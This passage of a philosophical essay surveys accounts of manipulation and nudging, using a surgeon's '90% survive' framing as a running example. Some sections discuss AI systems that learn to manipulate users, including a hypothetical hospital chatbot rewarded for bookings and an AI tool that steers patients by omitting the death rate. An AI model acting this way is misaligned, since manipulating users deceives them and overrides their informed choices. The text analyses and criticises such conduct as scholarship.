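### Disregard for reasons

Klenk thinks these accounts focus too much on what manipulators intend to do to people. He describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but has noticed that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters are under no pressure and their beliefs about the environment are sound, yet Klenk thinks she manipulates them. He says the same of the school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils will take more of it. The manager wants them to eat well, and if they choose their lunch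 for no good reason, that is a side effect of his plan.

According to Klenk, neither the politician nor the manager chose a method because it would reveal reasons to people. A method reveals reasons if it makes someone more likely to do what her reasons support, and to do it because she recognises those reasons. Both arguments and emotional appeals can do this. On Klenk's account, a persuader would have chosen a different method if hers had not revealed reasons to the target, whereas a manipulator would have kept hers as long as it worked.

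Suppose a surgeon has learned that patients who hear "90% survive" usually agree to the operation. Under Klenk's condition, she is manipulating them if she would still use the phrase even if it left them just as willing but confused about the risk. This holds even though they in fact understand the risk perfectly well.

Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar wants you to believe something false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Similarly, a manipulator might use a sound argument or a sulk, depending on which will work. On this account, people who habitually sulk or use charm to get their way can count as manipulative even if they don't plan to lead anyone astray. The account also doesn't require people to care about everyone they influence. A marketer who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new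 medicine doesn't manipulate the people who read it, even if he doesn't care about them.

The account probably covers too much. Barnhill points out that asking someone on a date in a cute, flirtatious way needn't be manipulation. But people flirt because it works, and few of them wonder whether flirting reveals reasons. Klenk accepts that lovers manipulate each other and thinks it is often harmless, so he uses the word more widely than most people do.

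Klenk adds a second condition, that the method the influencer chooses would in fact reveal reasons, and he counts anyone who violates either condition as a manipulator. Read literally, this means an honest doctor whose diagram only confuses the patient would count as a manipulator. Klenk presumably doesn't want that result, since he also describes manipulation as a lack of intention to reveal reasons. He grants that the idea of revealing reasons needs more work.

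### Doing without a definition

Faced with so many counterexamples, some philosophers have concluded that no definition of manipulation will succeed. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that people associate manipulation with pressure, deceptiveness, shrewdness and several other features, but that none of these is necessary or sufficient. Barnhill finds this view tempting, and jokes that she will fall back on it when someone raises "seventeen counter-examples" to her own account.

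Cohen developed a similar view in a 2025 book, *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, so that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clearest cases. A metaphor ties the cases together: the influencer operates the other person like a machine. According to Cohen, the metaphor fits better the more of the following features are present, and the stronger they are:

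- The influencer intends to work the person in this machine-like way.
- The influence operates by getting into the person's head.
- It exploits her psychological vulnerabilities.
- It isn't transparent.
- It has effects that she doesn't want.
- It differs from what people would expect in the situation.

Dr Rasmussin's choice of words has nearly all of these features. The nurse's approach with the heart medicine has fewer, since her patient can see what she is doing and smiles at it. Cohen thinks there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence, so there may be no answer to whether the nurse manipulates her patient. This view matches how people talk, but a hospital writing a rule for its staff would still have to draw a line somewhere.

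The dispute continues in an exchange between Noggle and Cohen, which De Marco and Davies announce in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* for the September 2026 issue. Commentaries by four other philosophers are to follow in March 2027.

In 2022 Barnhill advised people working in applied ethics to identify the specific feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation, and to ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. They can do this without first agreeing on what manipulation is. One critic of "90% survive" might object that the patient never saw the death rate, and another that the hospital picked the phrase to fill its operating theatres. Adding the death rate would answer the first objection but not necessarily the second.

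Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument about regulation. He doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but thinks an approximate definition can identify the kinds of manipulation that the law should address. That seems right for most purposes. Barnhill's advice works less well once a law or company policy forbids "manipulation" by name, because someone then has to decide what the word covers.

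### When no person chose the words

Most of these accounts depend on what the influencer intends, believes or cares about, so it isn't obvious how to apply them when software chooses the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content and notifications on a platform's users and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. Such an algorithm could easily end up using influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them.

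Klenk notes that website owners can already do something like this with automated A/B testing, in which software compares two designs and adopts the one that performs better. The winning design may be manipulative even though the owner only wanted more sales. A hospital could run the same kind of test on its consent pages and end up with the "90% survive" wording without anyone having preferred it.

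Even human manipulators may need less intention than one would expect. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what you want and to be reckless about how you do it, and that you needn't be aware of this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend that. Small children also seem able to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans.

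But Joan and the children have minds, whereas most philosophers doubt that current AI systems have intentions. One response is to drop the requirement of intent. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, does so by asking what it takes to be a victim of manipulation, separately from what it takes to be a manipulator. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Othello's belief that his wife had betrayed him would still be flawed in the same way. If the belief had come from a bad dream, Othello would have been tragically mistaken, but nobody would call him a victim of manipulation.

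Klenk argues that manipulated behaviour results from an injustice, such as a violation of Othello's right to the truth, and that technology can cause injustices whether or not it has a mind. If a consent page that nobody wrote on purpose gives only the figure "90% survive", whether it leaves the patient manipulated depends on whether she was entitled to more information. One advantage of this account is that we don't need to settle any questions about machine minds. But it also implies that every case of manipulated behaviour involves an injustice, and it is hard to find one in the example of the nurse who got her patient to take his medicine. Klenk says that the injustice may be very small.

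The opposite response is to hold that manipulation requires intent and accept that these systems don't manipulate anyone. Graff reached a similar conclusion about algorithmic curation. This response reserves the word "manipulation" for agents we can sensibly blame. But if two patients read the same sentence on the same page, with the same effect, only the one whose version a person had chosen would count as manipulated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many readers will probably dislike both responses.

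As a compromise, others hold that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense (Pepp and colleagues) or write of "manipulation-like" influences (Sven Nyholm). This fits ordinary speech, since people do say that an app is manipulating them. But it doesn't settle the practical question of whether the objections to manipulation also apply to something that only resembles it.

The last proposal is that carelessness is enough for manipulation. In one version, a system is manipulative if its designers didn't take sufficient care to prevent it from influencing users in manipulative ways. This handles the A/B test well, because it focuses on the people who could have checked the winning page before adopting it. But a developer might test thoroughly for framing effects and still miss one. On this view, the system wouldn't have manipulated the patient, even though she would be no better off than if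 the developer had been careless.

In Klenk's version, whether an influence is manipulative depends on its function. The "watch next" suggestion on a video site is there to keep people watching, not to show them reasons to watch, so it is manipulative whatever its designers intended. He admits that this risks making all generative AI manipulative, since the function of predicting plausible text isn't to reveal reasons to anybody. The word could then not be used to tell good systems from bad ones.

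As a first step towards something more discriminating, he suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this particular user. A tool with that aim would probably have given the patient both the survival rate and the death rate. A draft with only one would be a warning sign, though not proof.

### Four things to measure

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to break manipulation into parts that researchers could measure. It focuses on manipulation that an AI system learns without its designers intending it, and describes this along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The axes could be applied, for example, to a chatbot that a hospital trains by rewarding it whenever a patient books an operation.

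A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decisions, the relevant facts about its surroundings and the reward, with arrows for what affects what. If a path runs from the chatbot's choice of words through the patient's fear of surgery to the reward, the chatbot has an incentive to influence that fear. It might never act on the incentive, perhaps because it had too little training. A system can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet, which a diagram of its reward alone wouldn't show. For real systems, it is often unclear what the diagram should contain.

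Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't imply that the system is conscious or that its designers aren't responsible. One possible test is to change the consequences of what the system does and see whether it adapts. If "90% survive" stopped producing bookings and the chatbot reliably switched to another phrase that did produce them, that would look more like planning than chance.

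There was no agreed measure of intent when they wrote, which is a reason to leave intent out of a definition of manipulation. But during training, a system may try phrases more or less at random and happen to produce a manipulative one once. Without some notion of intent, that accident could count as manipulation.

In this scheme, covertness is a matter of degree. Asking patients whether they were aware of the influence is the simplest way to measure it, but they may be wrong about how the chatbot works, and the question itself may prompt them to say that the chatbot influenced them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't assent.

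This seems wrong about the patient who took a drug to keep his doctor happy. He knew what was going on and could have refused, but the doctor hadn't persuaded him that it was the best drug.

Harm is difficult to assess because it requires a comparison. We could ask whether the patient ended up worse off than she would have been without the chatbot, but without it she might have read a leaflet or talked to a surgeon whose usual wording could also have influenced her. Carroll and colleagues raise the same problem for recommender systems, which choose what people see online. Those systems could be compared with random posts, the newest posts or a competitor's system, and choosing between these involves a value judgment.

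Ignoring harm and treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid that judgment, but it would also classify some systems as manipulative for doing their job. One of their examples is software that orders maths exercises to help students learn. Its purpose is to change what students believe.

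## Why manipulation is wrong and when it may be justified

The nurse who flirted with her patient until he took his heart medicine probably did him good. Even if she manipulated him, as Barnhill thinks, it isn't obvious that she did anything wrong. If we defined "manipulation" as wrongful influence, as "murder" means wrongful killing, we would have to decide whether the nurse acted wrongly before we could call what she did manipulation. The philosopher Allen Wood argues against definitions of this kind because he thinks words like "manipulation" are more useful when they refer to facts that could give us a reason to condemn an act.

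### How wrong is it?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an extreme case to distinguish views about when manipulation is wrong. Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and won't say where. Irving, an FBI interrogator, can find out by manipulating her. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, he mustn't do it, however many people die. Kant notoriously took this position on lying, but few philosophers take it on manipulation.

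Others think manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong to some extent, though other considerations may outweigh this. They can accept Irving's manipulation because of the lives it will save. A third view is that manipulation is only presumptively wrong, so in some situations nothing counts against it. People who hold this view can also accept Irving's manipulation, since they can say that the presumption doesn't protect someone hiding a bomb.

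If Irving learns that an honest appeal to Tonya would work just as well, he should switch to it on the pro tanto view but has no moral reason to do so on the presumptive view. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes this as the difference between an exception, which outweighs a wrong, and an exemption, which removes it.

Marcia Baron combines the two views. Playwrights do nothing wrong when they work on an audience's emotions, nor do footballers when they mislead opponents about which way they will run. Outside such settings, manipulation is pro tanto wrong. This seems the most plausible position, and it is fairly demanding in medicine, because a patient discussing an operation hasn't agreed to anything like a game or a play. A doctor may be justified in manipulating her for her own good, but not if a plain explanation would have worked.

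### Harm

Much manipulation is wrong partly because it hurts people. A clinic that talks a patient into an operation she doesn't need exposes her to pain and risk for its own profit. But harm can't be the whole explanation, because people can also object to manipulation that helped them. The nurse's patient might well be annoyed to learn why she had flirted with him, and showing him his improved test results wouldn't fully answer his complaint. Similarly, showing that nudges make people better off doesn't settle the argument about them.

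A broader version of the harm explanation concerns who makes the decision. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives a Kantian objection to manipulation, based on dignity and autonomy, and a welfarist one, based on how well people's lives go. The welfarist objection is that manipulators replace people's choices about their own lives with the choices of outsiders, who are likely to know less. A patient usually knows better than her hospital how much she would mind a year of side effects. This is a good reason to distrust a general policy of nudging patients for their own good, since some nudges will be mistaken. But it doesn't explain why a patient might still object when the hospital guessed right about her.

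One could accept that result. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, judges manipulation by whose interests it serves. But it also says that acceptable influence should be transparent and allow informed refusal, and someone could violate both conditions while still serving the user's interests.

Another way to save the explanation is to count manipulation itself as a harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many ethicists do so, on the grounds that manipulated people aren't in control of their own behaviour. On that reasoning, the underlying objection is to the loss of control, so we need to know whether manipulation involves one.

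### Autonomy

A person is autonomous, roughly, if she runs her life by her own decisions. Manipulation seems to interfere with her autonomy even when it helps her, which is why Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, says that nudges can benefit people and still be undesirable on balance. This interference explains the annoyance of the nurse's patient better than harm does.

But manipulation can also protect a person's decisions. Suppose instead that Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He has supported a choice she made autonomously, yet an honest way of doing so would have been better. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy has trouble explaining why. They could deny that Irving did anything even slightly wrong. Or they could say that he undermined her autonomy for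 an evening to protect it in the long run, but this won't satisfy anyone who thinks we shouldn't trade autonomy now for autonomy later.

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that autonomy explains very little here. Her argument has two parts:

- Manipulation doesn't take away the victim's ability to choose. It usually depends on her making a choice, so it leaves her autonomy intact.
- An autonomous person wouldn't reasonably object to all manipulation. Much of it is harmless or valuable, and people falling in love do a great deal of it.

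The second part is easier to answer, because a defender of autonomy can say that the manipulation we would accept from a lover isn't the wrongful kind. Answering the first part requires a richer idea of autonomy than being able to choose. One reply is that a person with false beliefs, or under pressure, is less able to achieve the ends she has chosen for herself.

Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, develop this reply for deception. They take Buss to assume that people act autonomously whenever they make the choice they see as justified. The example of Columbus partly supports her. He set out believing he might reach India, and his mistake didn't make the voyage any less his own decision. But he knew he was gambling. Martin and Strudler contrast him with Cordelia, in Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, whom Johannes tricks into believing that he loves her. They propose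 that the deeper a person's factual error, the less her choice expresses her autonomy, unless the error is her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble.

That principle doesn't help the patient who reads "90% survive", because she hasn't made a factual error. Martin and Strudler's other argument fits her case better. When Cordelia trusts Johannes, she stops checking what he tells her and so lets him make part of her decision. If he abuses that trust, he compromises her autonomy. A patient who relies on a doctor or an AI tool to tell her what matters about an operation gives up part of her decision in a similar way, and someone could abuse her trust without telling her anything false.

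Martin and Strudler admit that benign deception is puzzling. Suppose your friend's wife is coming home from military service in Iraq and wants to surprise him, so you invent a reason you need his help at the airport. You have deceived him and apparently breached his trust, but you haven't wronged him. The patient's case seems different because she had a serious decision to make, whereas he only gave up an afternoon.

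### Using a person's own reasoning

Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is "interested in reasons not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". On this view, a surgeon wrongs a patient if he tells her "90% survive" only because those words get patients to sign the consent form. He is operating her like a device when he should be reasoning with her.

This idea comes from Kant, who thought we must not treat people as mere means. It needs to be applied with some care, because Kant's picture of a rational person is rather intellectual. If respect required us to appeal only to the intellect, a doctor couldn't comfort a frightened patient without insulting her.

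Massimo Renzo offers a subtler version, based on his claim that manipulators exploit people's capacity to act on reasons. The surgeon's plan works only if the patient makes a decision, so the surgeon is using her own agency to get what he wants. This is a very clear case of treating someone as a means. Renzo's version also avoids Buss's objection, because he agrees that the patient still makes a choice.

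This applies less obviously when the manipulator wants only what the patient wants. Renzo answers that someone who manipulates you into achieving your own goal still imposes an end on you, namely that you achieve it. You should have been free to decide whether and how to pursue the goal. This explains well why a patient might recover and still be indignant. It is less convincing if Tonya had asked Irving in advance to use any trick that would stop her going back to her partner, because he would then be carrying out her plan.

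Noggle's more recent and less dramatic explanation is that if manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes, it is bad because mistakes are bad. But when a patient gives too much weight to a reassuring figure and still ends up with the right treatment, the mistake does very little harm. Noggle's explanation may not adequately account for why people often experience manipulation as a violation.

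### Other rights, or nothing wrong at all

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that all these explanations are mistaken, and that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right of the victim's. She supports this with cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse and seems to do nothing wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the ties look cheap by comparison. A basketball player taunts an opponent about playing it safe, and the opponent starts taking foolish shots. A negotiator plays on a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender, and owes him no apology.

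Parmer isn't persuaded, because police who lock up the hostage taker don't owe him an apology either, yet locking people up is wrong unless something justifies it. Parmer adds that the sales and sports tactics are morally controversial, and that if they are permissible, it may be because competitors accept certain conventions.

Parmer also thinks Gibert is too quick to claim that people have particular rights. In one example, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue wouldn't want him. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of such rights and this one is very close to the right against manipulation that Gibert wants to do without.

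Renzo has also criticised Gibert's view. If Gibert is right, Tom can complain only about the other rights that Molly infringed. On Renzo's account, Molly also used Tom's ability to draw conclusions as a means of getting a date, which is wrong in itself.

Gibert's view works better in medicine than in romance, because patients already have rights that don't depend on any theory of manipulation. A surgeon who conceals the death rate may infringe a patient's right to relevant information. The right at stake is harder to name if the patient's leaflet gives the death rate and the surgeon emphasizes the survival rate.

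In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies any presumption against manipulation. He argues that manipulation can't be pro tanto wrong because deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy are each absent from some cases. He doesn't think it is inherently bad either, since people constantly use it as a "social lubricant", for example to calm someone's insecurities so that a conversation can go well.

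This is partly a disagreement about words. Cohen counts many harmless kindnesses as manipulation, and anyone who uses the word more narrowly can accept what he says about them. Cohen would still have to explain what makes the wrongful cases wrong.

### What the relationship allows

In *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003), Patricia Greenspan suggests that the victim's complaint is about unfair terms of social exchange, "something on the order of price-fixing". We let other people's reactions influence us all the time, but manipulators take more than their fair share of control over our choices. How much control is fair depends on the relationship. A teacher may hide the frustrations of her subject to keep beginners enthusiastic, and a friend may steer your thoughts away from your troubles, because we give teachers and friends some licence to influence us this way.

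The licence has limits. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens safely, but this didn't mean he agreed to a mutiny. Existing unfairness can also change what is acceptable. Greenspan finds it fairly benign, for example, when an employee whose boss ignores her suggestions lets him think one of them was his own idea.

Manipulation can be unfair even when its target knows about it. In one of Greenspan's examples, colleagues put a professor with a reputation for high standards in charge of a tenure committee because they don't want to be seen criticising the candidate themselves. She knows what they are doing and agrees with them about the candidate, but she can still resent being their puppet. A hospital could treat a trusted doctor in much the same way by having her present an AI tool's recommendation as her own.

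Suppose a salesperson, a doctor and a chatbot each tell a patient, "90% of patients survive this operation," without mentioning the death rate.

A patient knows that a private clinic's salesperson is paid to sell operations. She expects him to present the clinic favourably and can allow for that, so he betrays little trust by doing it. He betrays more if he introduces himself as a "patient adviser", because he then benefits from trust that people don't give to salespeople. He could also wrong her openly, by being so enthusiastic that she would feel rude saying no.

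The patient trusts the doctor to pick out the facts that matter, so the omission is more serious. But she also expects the doctor to comfort her. If she has already heard both figures and made up her mind, "90% survive" may be what she wants to hear on the way to the operating theatre. If she is still deciding, the doctor has treated permission to reassure her as permission to decide for her. The patient can broaden that permission, for instance by saying that she would rather have a recommendation than statistics.

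Nobody has settled the terms between the patient and the chatbot. The patient may treat it like a reference book or a doctor, when the hospital that runs it has set it up to sell. Greenspan objects to arrangements in which one side keeps the terms vague so that the other can't challenge them, and this looks like one. Labeling the answer "AI-generated" wouldn't help much, because the patient also needs to know on whose behalf the chatbot is advising her and what it tends to leave out.

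The patient may have a complaint even if nobody chose the chatbot's words, since Greenspan allows that habits of group decision-making can put unfair pressure on people without anyone planning it. She can complain to whoever gave her the chatbot and did not explain its purpose.

### Steering a patient towards the best treatment

Finally, suppose the operation is best for the patient by her own standards. A hospital has set up its AI tool to encourage surgery in such cases, and the tool gives her only the survival rate. She agrees and recovers well. Later she realizes that she would have refused if she had read "10% die".

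If manipulation is wrong only when it causes harm, a patient who was steered to a good result has no complaint about her own treatment. She could still object to the hospital's policy, which will sometimes steer people wrongly. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) adds that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may gradually lose some of their capacity for independent judgment, a harm that one patient's good result wouldn't reveal.

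Defenders of autonomy could disagree about this case. The tool helped her achieve what she wanted, but by exploiting her trust. Buss would point out that she made the choice herself. On Renzo's account, the hospital wronged her even though it wanted only her recovery. Gibert would ask whether she had a right to the missing figure, and Cohen would look for a specific fault, such as exploitation, without presuming there was one. Greenspan's judgment would depend largely on whether the hospital had led her to expect a recommendation or a neutral summary.

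The tool might instead give her several good arguments for surgery and omit only the facts that it predicts would mislead her. Breakey (2023) discusses a similar case between two people, in which Anna gives Bob accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes is true, but deliberately withholds facts that she expects would mislead him. Breakey argues that Anna has "rationally" manipulated Bob. If so, a tool can still be manipulative when it uses one-sided arguments instead of a clever framing.

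On the pro tanto view, the hospital has no excuse for leaving out one figure if the patient would have agreed after seeing both, because it gained nothing by the omission. The omission changes the decision only for patients who would otherwise refuse, and they have the most to complain about. To justify steering them, the hospital would first have to show that it couldn't have given them both figures and explained openly why it thought a 10% risk was worth taking.

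## Tests for an acceptable nudge

A hospital that gives a patient both the survival rate and the death rate still has to put one of them first. Thaler and Sunstein argue that because something always influences people's choices, there is little point in objecting when a hospital picks the influence with its patients' welfare in mind. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the crowded subway car showed, deliberate influence isn't excused just because some influence is unavoidable.

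The remaining argument is that nobody can fairly demand a consent form that has no influence on patients, but even this covers fewer nudges than it seems to. The philosopher Victor Kumar has objected that a deliberate nudge may add an influence that wouldn't otherwise have been there. A hospital has to word the risk somehow, but it doesn't have to print a frightening photograph beside it. Neil Levy, who defends nudges in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), answers that without the nudge some other feature of the situation would have swayed people just as much. That is plausible in a supermarket, where shopkeepers arrange most of the shelves to sell something, but less so for a plain consent form.

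If influence is sometimes unavoidable and not always innocent, people who write medical information need a way to tell which nudges are acceptable. According to Kiener, the debate has moved towards three conditions: transparency, easy resistibility and rationality. Defenders of nudging and many of its critics accept these conditions, but the two sides disagree about what the conditions require and how many nudges satisfy them.

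### Transparency

A hospital can be open about a nudge in several ways. It can disclose the particular nudge by telling the patient that it gave the survival rate because people find it less frightening than the death rate. It can announce that it uses nudges in general, perhaps on its website. Or it can disclose its intention by saying it hopes she will agree to the operation, without explaining how the page encourages her to. A patient who has read only the general announcement doesn't know which sentences to be careful with.

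The philosopher Luc Bovens proposed that a watchful person should be able, in principle, to unmask a nudge, even if nobody announces it. Fruit at eye level meets this condition, but a subliminal message doesn't. "90% survive" is harder to classify because a patient can unmask it only if she thinks of framing effects. A watchful statistician might do that, but someone who received a diagnosis an hour ago probably won't.

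*"Nudge" in the clinical consultation* (Aggarwal, Davies and Sullivan, 2014) describes two imaginary patients with breast cancer. Eve would benefit from chemotherapy but is afraid of it, so her doctor tells her she has an 85% chance of avoiding a serious infection. Jennifer wants chemotherapy that would hardly help her, and her doctor tells her that 15% of patients get an infection that puts them in hospital. Eve also hears that chemotherapy doubles her chance of being alive in ten years, while Jennifer hears that 99 out of 100 women like her would get no benefit.

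Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that a doctor could rebut the charge of manipulation by telling the patient that he is presenting the information this way to help them understand why he thinks a treatment is best. Disclosing his intention is better than saying nothing, but Eve still wouldn't know that he could have described the infection risk as 15%. If he told her that too, he would be disclosing the particular nudge, and it would lose most of its effect.

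### Easy resistibility

Thaler and Sunstein require nudges to be easy and cheap to avoid, but they admit that they have no clear definition of "easily avoided". *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (Saghai, 2013) supplies one. An influence is easily resistible if the person can effortlessly oppose it when she doesn't want to do what it encourages. She must be able to notice the pressure and stop herself from giving in, and nothing about the influence or her circumstances should seriously weaken those abilities. In a reply to commentators, Saghai (2013) made the absence of such weakening influences and circumstances the core of the definition.

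People may be able to resist influences that nobody has pointed out to them. Saghai cites psychological research suggesting that people unconsciously monitor their own behaviour and notice when it conflicts with what they want. For example, a vegetarian who reaches for a sandwich placed at eye level will probably notice that it contains ham.

Kiener separates two readings of the condition that a nudge be easy to resist. The effort reading is that resisting shouldn't take unusual willpower, and the skill reading is that it shouldn't take special psychological knowledge. A guilt trip may fail the effort reading even though everyone knows how guilt trips work. Telling a patient that "90% survive" puts no pressure on her, but it fails the skill reading if she needs to know about framing effects to discount it.

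Saghai also lists the circumstances that typically weaken people's resistance: time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction, mental overload and submission to perceived authority. A patient waiting to discuss an operation could be experiencing all of these, so a technique that is easy to resist in a cafeteria may not be easy to resist in a hospital. When a technique preserves people's options but isn't easy to resist, Saghai calls it a "behavioural prod" instead of a nudge. One example of an influence that isn't easy to resist is a television advertisement for a medicine in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people.

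For policies that affect many people, Saghai judges resistibility by the average member of the group. *Shifting the concept of nudge*, a response to Saghai, argues that the definition requires asking whether the influence is easy to resist from the perspective of the person concerned. The difference matters when most patients can easily resist the influence of a sentence but an exhausted patient can't. A hospital that writes one page for everybody has to rely on averages, but it should at least consider the average patient rather than the average healthy adult.

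Saghai points out a larger gap in the condition. A person who has no preference yet can't want to resist. Saghai concludes that easy resistibility doesn't apply to influences that create a preference where none existed, and that these aren't nudges. Many patients have no preference when they first hear about an operation. The monitoring that alerts the vegetarian wouldn't help them, because the influence doesn't conflict with anything they already want.

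Saghai allows that an influence may be easy to resist and still be impermissible. Some choices, including certain choices about reproduction and the end of life, matter so much to how a person's life goes that other people should control them as little as possible, and even a mild nudge may be too much. One could reasonably say the same of the choice whether to have an operation that kills one patient in ten.

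### Process rationality

A patient who chooses her treatment by tossing a coin may happen to choose the best one, but she hasn't decided rationally. Process rationality means deciding by a procedure that tends to give accurate results, whatever the result in a particular case. Most writers on nudges care more about process rationality than about the outcome. Roughly, they require that a nudge neither damage a person's decision-making nor exploit existing flaws in it.

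In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas separates the objection that a nudge damages a person's thinking from the objection that it exploits a bias. A nudge can exploit a bias without making anyone's thinking worse. If a patient will react to the wording however the hospital phrases it, choosing the reassuring version only determines which way her bias pushes her.

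Andreas Schmidt, whose defence of nudges Douglas examines, thinks that many nudges do neither. He starts from an unusual view of rationality, on which a way of deciding is rational if, given a person's psychology, it reliably helps her achieve her goals in the kind of environment she is in. The process needn't be slow or conscious. Taking the first dish you see is a sensible habit in a canteen that puts the good food first. The manager of a bad canteen can therefore make people's quick choices more rational by rearranging the food.

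On this view, "90% survive" might improve a patient's decision if the death rate would have scared her away from an operation that suits her. But Schmidt's definition refers to what works reliably. If the hospital gives only the survival rate for every operation, even those she would do better without, her habit of trusting a reassuring figure will often mislead her. Whether the wording supports her rationality therefore depends partly on how the hospital presents its other operations.

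In 2010, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised an objection to nudging that this defence doesn't fully answer. Even supposing that nudges leave people's decision-making no worse than before, they thought that an organised effort to shape people's choices by means other than rational persuasion was a disrespectful form of control. Their objection would apply even to a patient who reasons well while someone else steers the choice.

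Douglas gives an example that supports their worry, although he uses it for a different purpose. The staff of a chilly prison cafeteria notice that prisoners drink too little water, so they spray a hormone into the air that makes people thirsty. The prisoners know about the spray but have nowhere else to eat. Thirst normally serves people's goals well, and the spray makes it serve them better, so on Schmidt's account the staff have neither exploited irrationality nor damaged anyone's rationality. Yet most people would feel that the staff had failed to treat the prisoners as rational agents. If so, a nudge can meet the rationality condition and still fail to respect people.

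### Nudges as recommendations

The problem in the prison seems to be that nobody gave the prisoners a reason to drink. Levy argues that nudges typically do give people reasons. He takes one of his main ideas from Gerd Gigerenzer's 2015 article *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, which objects to justifying nudges by people's supposed irrationality. When someone makes an option the default, puts it first or describes it favourably, other people take this as an implicit recommendation. Following a recommendation isn't irrational, even if you would have chosen differently without it.

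In an experiment that Levy discusses, researchers described a patient to lung specialists and asked whether to order a CT scan, and 54% ordered one. Other specialists were told that an emergency doctor had already ordered the scan but that it hadn't taken place, and 71% let it go ahead. The researchers blamed a bias, because they thought only the clinical facts should have mattered. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is also evidence about what the patient needs. He seems to be right, although a specialist who could assess the patient independently shouldn't give that evidence too much weight.

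If Levy's argument works, it suggests also testing whether a nudge gives the person a good reason. He accepts that some nudges give bad reasons. In his view, a badly chosen default harms someone's autonomy the way a bad argument does, rather than by bypassing her reasoning.

The argument is weaker when the person who chose the nudge has no relevant knowledge. Suppose a web designer with no medical training puts surgery at the top of a hospital's list of treatments because its picture fits the layout. Patients may assume that the doctors recommend surgery, just as they might if a surgeon had chosen the order, but nobody who understands their illness has recommended anything.

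Douglas argues that such people perceive a recommendation without recognising one. He compares them to someone who finds receipts on the ground and always assumes that a stranger dropped them to recommend the shop. Even if a stranger did once drop a receipt for that reason, this person hasn't recognised the recommendation, because she would have assumed it was one anyway. Similarly, shoppers would presumably favour the food at eye level even if the staff had arranged the shelves at random.

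Levy could answer that the hospital's patients reasoned sensibly from misleading evidence, like people who believe a plausible lie. That seems fair, but it means the value of the reason depends on who chose the order and why, which patients usually can't see. Similarly, an AI model may have plenty of medical knowledge, but the order in which it lists treatments is worth following only if that knowledge determined it.

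### Experiments on disclosure

If people respond to nudges as recommendations, it should matter to them why someone arranged the options that way. Douglas cites an experiment by Kroese and colleagues (2016), who arranged food to make some products more noticeable. Of 91 participants exposed to the nudge, only 3 could correctly identify it afterwards. The nudge was equally effective whether or not the researchers disclosed their motives. Douglas reports similar results from Steffel and colleagues (2016) and Bruns and colleagues (2018).

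He takes this as evidence that people respond to how prominent an option is, not to the intention behind it. That reading is reasonable, but shoppers may already assume that whoever put the fruit in front of them meant well, in which case the disclosure told them nothing new.

The results also undermine the excuse that a nudge has to stay secret to work, so a hospital can probably tell patients about its nudges without making them ineffective. But they also suggest that telling people may not protect them much. A patient could read that the hospital chose to quote the survival rate to reassure her, and be just as reassured as if she hadn't been told. That is no problem if she was happy to go along with the nudge, but if she tried to discount it and failed, the hospital has met the transparency condition without giving her any more control. An experiment that records only what people choose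 can't distinguish between these two cases.

Choosing surgery is also very different from choosing a snack. A patient whose life is at risk may study a disclosure much more carefully than a shopper would, or she may be too frightened to take it in.

### Betty and Alan

Kiener uses two deliberately awkward cases to argue that none of the three conditions correctly identifies which nudges undermine a patient's consent.

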